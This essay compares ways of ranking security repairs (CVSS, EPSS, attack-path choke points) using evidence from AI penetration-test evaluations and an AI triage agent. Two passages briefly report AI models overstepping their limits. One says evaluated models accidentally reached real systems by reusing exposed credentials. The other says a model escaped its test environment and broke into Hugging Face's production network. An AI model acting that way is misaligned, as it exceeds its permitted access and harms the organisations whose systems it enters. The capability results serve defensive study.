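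Lin and colleagues noticed that the best professionals tended to use a finding to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. On one machine, ARTEMIS reported minor misconfigurations but missed a flaw that gave full control, which 80% of the professionals found. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. When they told it only which machine to examine, it found one of the four. It could exploit these flaws but often failed to notice them, and Stephens also considered noticing the scarce skill in chaining.

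The university already scanned its machines every month and set repair deadlines by severity, but every professional still found at least one critical weakness that gave system or administrator access. The weaknesses they used included outdated server software and default or weak passwords. The outdated software suggests the university hadn't finished the repairs its policy required, and weak passwords often don't appear on a list of scored flaws.

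Fixing the most severe weaknesses would have removed much of what the testers found. The study can't show whether those fixes would have stopped an intruder, because the testers had no single target to reach. The test took place on a real network, but the defence wasn't entirely realistic because IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

### Thirty-two steps across a simulated company

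ARTEMIS used models from 2025. Newer models have completed much longer attacks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April. This range simulates a small company network with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI planted a route for models to find.

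Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results for a later version of the same model, which also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The table also includes results from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI described in December.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
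| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The improvement on The Last Ones shows how slightly more reliable steps can make a model much more likely to complete a long chain. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete three runs in ten, and a 98.4% chance to complete six in ten. With only ten runs for each version, some of the difference could also be luck.

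The hardest steps seem to have come later in the attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April the model completed 22 steps on average. Since three runs reached all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally difficult, those seven would have stopped after about 12 on average. Defenders may therefore still have time to catch an intruder after the first machine is compromised.

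Computing also reports that the model did better with more computing power, and that AISI had given it explicit instructions and access. The Last Ones can't show whether real attacks depend on low-scored flaws, because its designers chose the weaknesses on the attack route.

### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started without login credentials, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section.

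GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its five-hour figure from the fastest run, which cost about $50. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than three hours of human work. It took about a fifth of the three days that CISA allows federal agencies for their most urgent repairs.

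The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Even at that rate, an attacker who could try twice would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A failed test may also reflect the software controlling the model as much as the model itself. In the ARTEMIS study, GPT-5 scored 53.2, 38.6 or 19.4 depending on that software.

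Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a much smaller gap on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of simulated network attack tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94%. A difference of that size can matter a lot in a long attack, because a model with a 94% chance of completing each independent step would complete 32 in a row only about 14% of the time.

AISI emphasises a different explanation, which is that both Astra models carried out what it calls "original and experimental security research", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

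If newer models are mainly more reliable, they will complete long routes that a good attack graph already contains. If they can invent new steps, some of their routes will be missing from the graph. Ranking repairs by attack path would still help against the known routes, but defenders would also need barriers that work against unknown flaws. Wang and colleagues' *k*-zero-day measure can help with this by counting how many unknown flaws an attacker would need.

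### Whether severity ranking would have protected Zero Energy

At least one weakness in the Zero Energy range had no severity score, so a team working through a list of scored flaws would not have found it. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into a machine exposed to outsiders.

An attack graph based on the network's design would have left out the router's unintended connection, even though the network was small and experts had reviewed the design. Large companies have many more routers, and most have not had a government security agency review their designs, so their graphs could miss more connections.

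Known software flaws may have contributed too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 on machines that had only the updates available before September. The machines therefore lacked Microsoft's September and October updates, which together fixed about 2,400 flaws, though many of these must have been in products the range didn't use. AISI could measure how much updating helps by repeating the test on fully updated machines.

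Thesis9 gives no CVE numbers or severity scores for the weaknesses that the models exploited, so it is unclear whether fixing the highest-scored flaws would have stopped them. Any technique the models invented during the test had no score, so severity ranking could not have covered it. Fixing the highest-scored flaws might still have broken the chain if another step relied on a known flaw with a high score.

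Thesis9 also doesn't report whether the 23 successful runs shared a link. If they all did, that link was a choke point, and repairing it could have stopped every attack. The router setting may have been that link, since correcting it would have forced the models to break into an outward-facing machine first. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

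### Passwords and settings as links

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives a clearer example of links in an attack chain that have no severity scores. In its tests, an AI attacker succeeded on both simulated networks, which came from existing security exercises, when nobody was defending them. One network had about 20 machines. Its weaknesses included default passwords on network equipment, passwords reused across services, and a setting that stored passwords in a form an attacker could recover.

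None of these, except perhaps the default passwords, would normally have a CVE number, so fixing the highest-scored flaws would probably have left most of them available to the attacker. The networks also contained traces of earlier intrusions, including malware, so they resemble those of an organisation that an attacker has already entered.

During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems in similar ways, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Alexander Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). These incidents weren't controlled tests, so they can't show what share of attacks would succeed this way.

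Defenders can use the same abilities to find links that have no score. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several. Older attack-graph software, by contrast, could include a misconfiguration only if somebody had entered it or written a rule to detect it.

### How closely the tests resemble defended networks

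Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI team to investigate alerts and remove intruders, so the results don't establish whether the models would have avoided detection. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice one by GPT-6 Astra.

Irregular tested evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though only one of them beat Zero Energy. If models improve at crossing networks faster than at evading detection, detecting intruders will become more valuable relative to repairing individual flaws.

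Many organisations may not detect intruders either. In 2026, CISA teams tested two critical infrastructure organisations and gained control of the central Windows accounts at both. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few for a general estimate, but they show that having a security team doesn't guarantee a response. A range without defenders is a reasonable model of an organisation that detects nothing.

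Zero Energy was also unusually small and had no cloud systems, real users or old equipment, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows defences that didn't work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which protects some stored credentials. This could have affected the results, because the models proved their success by recovering a stored form of an administrator's password.

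These differences help to explain an apparent disagreement over whether the models can defeat hardened targets. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either (1) develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or (2) devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November gives GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers its own results to support the rating under the second criterion. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets.

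Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but it had missing updates, a misconfigured router and some defences turned off. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that models can break into a network with good but imperfect security, like those of many real organisations, but weaker evidence about a network where every hard barrier works.

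AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so its results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

Safeguards offer less protection once developers publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model from June. The two models performed about equally on three new, better-protected ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has roughly held. If the gap continues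 to hold, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, has commercial interests that bear on these results. It sells software for managing attack paths, and SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. AISI ran the tests itself, so this isn't a strong reason to doubt the results, but tests of other companies' models, which AISI intends to run, would make them more convincing.

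Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further than AISI, stating that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network. The consultancy sells cyber services and urges the United States to invest more in them. Its best example is an accident in July, when a model escaped its test environment, discovered new flaws and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that at least one model could get into a real organisation's network without a planted route. Because the flaws were new, Hugging Face could not have used severity scores to prioritise repairing them.

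## Whether ranking by path works better in practice

AI attackers crossed several test networks using stolen passwords and bad settings, which have no severity score. A map of attack paths can include both. The map helps only if it is accurate and up to date, and repairs based on it prevent more break-ins than the same amount of work on a simpler list. Researchers have studied the quality of these maps in some detail, but have much less evidence on whether using them prevents more break-ins.

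### What a team has to know about its own network

A path-based programme starts with an inventory. *VulRG* (2025), a method for ranking patches, records each machine's operating system, address, patch level, running services and settings, along with the maker, name and version of every program. It then searches the National Vulnerability Database for known flaws in those programs, so NIST's backlog affects it too.

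The team also has to know which machines can connect to each other. Alam (2026), in *PECR*, describes a ranking method for networks that link a company's branch offices. The method infers connections from routing rules, access rules and observed traffic. If the rules an administrator wrote differ from those running on a device, it marks the connection as unresolved rather than open or closed. This is a sensible precaution, since a misconfigured router gave the AI models a way into AISI's Zero Energy range.

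Identity data covers accounts, groups, permissions and who is logged in where. Most large companies keep much of it in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling access to Windows networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a survey in which about 70% of users had a path to their network's most privileged accounts and systems. *VulRG*'s inventory has no entry for accounts or permissions, so a map built from it alone would leave out most of these paths.

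Ranking by path also requires somebody to list the valuable targets. *VulRG* has six levels of importance, from public systems connected to non-critical data up to systems the organisation needs for its immediate operations. Microsoft's *Review attack paths*, the instructions for a commercial path-mapping tool, warns that the paths may not be fully representative if the customer hasn't defined all its critical assets or lacks licences for some of the products.

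All this information goes out of date. Alam proposes refreshing threat and exposure data at least daily, checking the inventory weekly, and recalculating immediately after a new KEV entry, a change in routing or a newly exposed machine. The paths in a directory map can change even faster. If an administrator logs in to an ordinary computer, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to take over the administrator's account. That path can disappear when the administrator logs out, so a map made at night could miss a path that exists every afternoon.

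### Ranking repairs by choke point

*VulRG* ranks patches by how much each one lowers the calculated risk, as in the earlier example with flaws A to D. A quicker method uses betweenness, a measure of how often each step lies on the shortest routes between other points on the map. *Thinking in Graphs* applied it to the results of an AI penetration test. The two highest-ranked steps came after the attacker's entry. Repairing the entry weakness took little effort but left parallel routes open. Another finding looked minor, but the map showed that it mattered because it connected two separately managed parts of the network, the kind of link that critics of CVSS worry about.

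Betweenness still scores each step separately, so two steps that always follow one another on the same routes both rank high, even though repairing either one makes the other much less urgent. A team therefore has to recalculate after each repair. Some targets also have no single choke point. In a model network in *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025), attackers could get through one machine by two routes, and defenders had to repair a flaw on each route to stop them.

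The best-known figures on choke points come from XM Cyber, which sells software for mapping attack paths. XM Cyber (2023) announced that organisations could eliminate nearly all attack paths to critical assets by fixing 2% of their exposures, a term that covers misconfigurations and exposed credentials as well as software flaws. The research firm Cyentia Institute analysed XM Cyber's data, and its *Visualizing the Value of Attack Path Choke Points for Prioritization* reported that a typical organisation had 11,000 exposures, about 200 of them on choke points. Its *2024 Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2024) put the total at 15,000 the following year, again with 2% on choke points.

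Cyentia Institute also describes a "99.6% reduction in the scope of remediation", which refers to the number of repairs. About one in four choke points led to at least 10% of an organisation's critical assets, so a team that fixed only those would make about 50 repairs instead of 11,000. The risk remaining after those repairs could be much larger than 0.4% of the original.

These figures count paths in a vendor's model of its customers' networks. They don't show whether customers who repaired their choke points had fewer break-ins, and an attacker may know a route that is missing from the model. Still, it is plausible that most exposures are dead ends. Cyentia Institute and XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) also found that the dangerous paths tended to run through credentials and permissions rather than CVEs. XM Cyber has a commercial interest in that finding, but it agrees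 with the tests on simulated networks.

### Testing whether a path is real

A penetration test can show whether a mapped attack path works and can remove many false alarms. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, cite a controlled study in which more than 80% of default warnings about publicly accessible cloud storage were false, and another in which active probes reduced false positives by 93% on average.

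A successful test is strong evidence that a path exists, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that none does. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, so a company that used it to test a similar network could have wrongly concluded that the network was safe.

AI has made such tests cheap enough to repeat often. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. But a company would have to limit what an agent could do on a live network, and those limits might keep it from finding some paths. *FORGE* (2026) notes that no automated system yet uses the results of exploitation tests to correct priority scores at scale. EPSS, for example, accounts for whether exploit code exists, but not whether anyone has verified that the code works.

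### An AI agent re-grades 9,967 cloud findings

Goldberg and Engelberg conducted the largest of these studies on live systems. They work for Sola Security, the vendor of the system they tested. Cloud security tools compare a customer's settings with a list of rules and report each violation as a finding. Every rule in the study gave all its findings the same severity, whatever the customer's environment. Goldberg and Engelberg had an AI agent reassess 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had rated high in eight production environments.

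The agent worked out how an attacker might exploit the problem, then looked for evidence in the affected resource, the resources connected to it and other security products' data. It lowered 58.5% of the findings, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. The table gives the deciding facts for the 4,772 changed findings where a direct query to the cloud provider could check them.

| Deciding fact | Share | Usual change |
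|---|---|---|
| The resource is unused or attached to nothing | 32.3% | Lowered |
| Outsiders can't reach it from the internet | 25.4% | Lowered |
| It really is exposed to the public | 19.4% | Raised |
| No live service runs behind it | 12.4% | Lowered |
| It accepts connections only from specific sources | 7.5% | Lowered |
| An account-wide setting blocks the problem | 3.0% | Lowered |

Among findings whose severity the agent changed and whose investigation records were recovered, 49.0% were decided by evidence from outside the flagged resource. That evidence came from connected resources in 29.8% of cases and from another product's data in 19.2%. For 62 of the 138 rules, the agent lowered the severity of some findings and raised that of others, so rewriting the rules would not have fixed the problem. These results are good evidence that a fixed severity leaves out facts that a defender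 needs.

Goldberg and Engelberg checked for errors by querying live cloud accounts without using the agent's own map. The queries confirmed 99.4% of the deciding facts they could settle. If every unchecked fact on a live resource counts as wrong, the figure falls to 81.8%. The checks covered only five types of resource, on one of the two platforms.

The agent could get a fact right and still assign the wrong grade if it missed another fact that mattered more. Goldberg and Engelberg did not measure how often this happened or rerun the agent to see whether it would reach the same verdicts. They also had no incident records, so they could not test whether attackers were more likely to exploit the findings that the agent raised.

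Some of the downgrades could also make chains harder to stop. In the study's main example, a rule flags a firewall setting that accepts connections from any address on an administrative port. The agent finds that only internal systems use the setting, so it lowers the finding from high to medium, but no further because the systems are still reachable from inside the network. If a team sets repair deadlines only for findings rated high or above, this finding no longer has one, even though an intruder with a foothold in the network could use the setting.

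### Removing false alarms and finding dangerous links

Goldberg and Engelberg gave the agent only high-severity findings, so it had no low or medium ones to raise. It raised 16.6% of them to critical, and a team sorting by severity would already have put those near the front of the queue. The study therefore shows that context can shorten a queue, but it did not test whether an agent can find the minor weaknesses that complete a chain.

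Showing that a low-rated finding is dangerous is harder than ruling out an attack, because an agent has to establish every step of a route that uses the finding. A single fact can rule out an attack, for instance that the flagged service isn't running.

The other reason is that dangerous links are probably rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent correctly identifies 90% of the cases it is looking for and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 6,000 of 10,000 high findings are false alarms, it lowers 5,400 correctly and 200 wrongly, so 96% of its downgrades are right. If 100 of 10,000 low findings are links in a dangerous path, it raises 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 15% of its upgrades are right. An agent that is excellent at lowering severity could therefore still be frustrating to use for raising it.

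Goldberg and Engelberg's agent needs more evidence to raise a severity than to lower it. This keeps the queue short, but it is an odd choice for security, since a wrong downgrade can leave an attack route open, which is worse than wasting a repair on a wrong upgrade. An agent designed to find links in exploit chains might need the opposite rule.

### Language models as triage analysts

In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to prioritise 384 real flaws from written descriptions by answering the four questions in a version of SSVC. They tried twelve styles of prompt and three imaginary organisations, such as a power plant, and ran each query three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

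The best model, Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 score of 0.79 for judging whether attackers were exploiting a flaw and 0.66 for judging whether they could automate the attack. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and its maximum is 1. But small errors added up. When Al Haddad and colleagues put the models' answers for the high-risk organisation through the decision table, exact agreement with the reference decisions was between 0.06 and 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four models chose actions that were too urgent more often than actions that were not urgent enough.

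These results are a poor guide to current models. Al Haddad and colleagues left out the most expensive models of the time, and the four they tested (the others were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1) are now several generations old. Mythos Preview's severity ratings usually matched those of Anthropic's contractors, although that task was different and probably easier.

Newer models can still exaggerate. In an example from *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a frontier model with access to tools inferred that an attacker could take over an account, although this was not in the bug report. The paper notes that consistent exaggeration does more damage to a queue than random errors because it reorders the queue. An agent looking for chains would be especially prone to exaggeration because it has to imagine what an attacker could do next.

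Language models may also be the wrong tool for forecasting attacks. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Roytman that the best language models did worse than statistical models at this task and cost far more to run. Roytman's company maintains EPSS, one of those statistical models, so he has a stake in the result.

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and found none that directly compared a model with human experts in a controlled test of analysts' decisions. Only seven had made their code, data or prompts public. Ullah and colleagues recommend using the models to support analysts rather than replace them.

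### Comparisons on equal effort

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of repairs and counts how many later attacks those repairs would have prevented. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, came close to this for CVSS and EPSS. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication, used each method to choose 5% of the flaws, and counted how many of those entered KEV in the next 180 days. They excluded flaws already in KEV.

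| | March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws available | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each method chose | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, chosen by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Chosen by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Chosen by neither | 21 | 6 |

EPSS did much better in 2025, but the 2026 result is too close to call. Many flaws had the same CVSS score of 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by choosing the earliest published, a rule that filled 1,678 of the 1,919 CVSS places in 2025. Depending on which tied flaws were chosen, CVSS could have caught from three to nine in 2025 and from one to five in 2026. A team could keep using CVSS and choose better among tied flaws by checking which ones an attacker can reach on its network.

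More than half of the flaws that later entered KEV were on neither list, so there is room for a better method. But Martinuz and Ceravolo could not include path-based prioritisation, because a public list of CVEs doesn't show how any company's machines connect. They also count every KEV entry the same way, whether attackers used the flaw to get in or later in a chain.

Some studies compare graph-based or context-aware methods with simpler ones, but they leave the value of attack paths uncertain:

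- *KEVGraph* (2026) ranks repairs to the packages that a program depends on. On a measure of how early a plan reaches flaws in KEV, its plan scored 0.997, sorting by EPSS 0.989 and sorting by CVSS 0.708. The graph thus added almost nothing to EPSS. The test included only five KEV flaws, and a graph of software packages is not a map of attack paths.
- *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) combines the likelihood of exploitation with network context. It beat CVSS on flaws scored 9.0 or higher, but the test used published data without real machines, so the network context played no part.
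- Alam compared *PECR* with simpler rankings on 100 invented records. Its order had a correlation of only 0.196 with that of CVSS and 0.221 with that of EPSS, where 1 means identical order. A simpler ranking with five factors, including some local context, reached 0.755. Attack paths make up only about 15% of *PECR*'s score, and without real attacks the test can't show which order is best.

Researchers have also checked path models against a real attack, which cut off electricity to as many as 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) reports that two path models, one from the defence company Lockheed Martin, identified the sequence of steps in the incident record. This is encouraging, but the modellers knew what the attackers had done. The study leaves the choice of repairs to later work.

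In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) applied several scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian network. They had to assume parts of its layout because the operator's configuration was not public. The systems often disagreed, and SSVC gave 621 of 659 records the same lowest-priority action. The paper also cites *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, which compared four systems on 600 flaws and found that only five ranked in every system's top 100. The choice of method changes which flaws a team repairs first, but disagreement alone doesn't show which method prevents more attacks.

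### Costs, and what path advocates reply

Small gaps in the data can make a ranking uncertain. When Alam removed 10% of the facts from the 100 invented records, 47 no longer had a definite priority band. In *Claude Mythos & Changes at the NVD*, XM Cyber says its software maintains a "digital twin", a working model of the customer's whole network, and continuously tests whether attackers could use each exposure. Microsoft says its path view reflects the latest state of the environment. Continuous updating helps with changes to systems the software monitors, but not with a router or cloud account that nobody has connected to the software.

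A ranking can also change before anyone acts on it. The median organisation took 43 days to fully repair a flaw listed in KEV in 2025, long enough for its network map to change many times. Advocates of ranking by path can reply that many useful repairs, such as removing a permission, are quicker than patches, but some permissions are essential. Ngo proposes software that shows an administrator one attack path at a time, lets them mark which permissions can be removed, and applies their answers to similar cases. Ngo's thesis also includes a separate model for placing decoys to give defenders as much time as possible to respond to an intruder, even in the worst case.

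Anyone can recalculate a CVSS score from its vector, but checking a path score requires a detailed map of the company's network, which the company has good reason to keep secret. Alam's answer is to store each path with the connections that support it, the alternatives the software rejected and the version of the map, so that an auditor with access could retrace the decision. Commercial products are further from this standard. Goldberg and Engelberg reviewed several vendors' AI triage agents and found no published, reproducible evaluation of whether the agents' revised ratings were correct.

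There is also no common score for paths. In *Identify attack paths and choke points*, Microsoft grades paths as high, medium or low according to internet exposure, permissions and the importance of the target. A high path at one company may have little in common with a high path at another, and a software supplier can't calculate either grade. XM Cyber says its reports can demonstrate a reduction in risk and prepare a customer for an audit. A regulator should be careful with such reports. Microsoft warns that paths may not appear when data is missing, so a company could seem safer after disconnecting a data source.

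Path-based prioritisation can be used alongside the common CVSS score. Suppliers can keep publishing CVSS vectors, which describe the access an attacker needs, and each customer can use its own map of attack paths to decide what to repair first. Regulators could then ask for evidence that is easier to compare, such as the result of a test of whether an independent tester could reach a named system from an ordinary employee's account.
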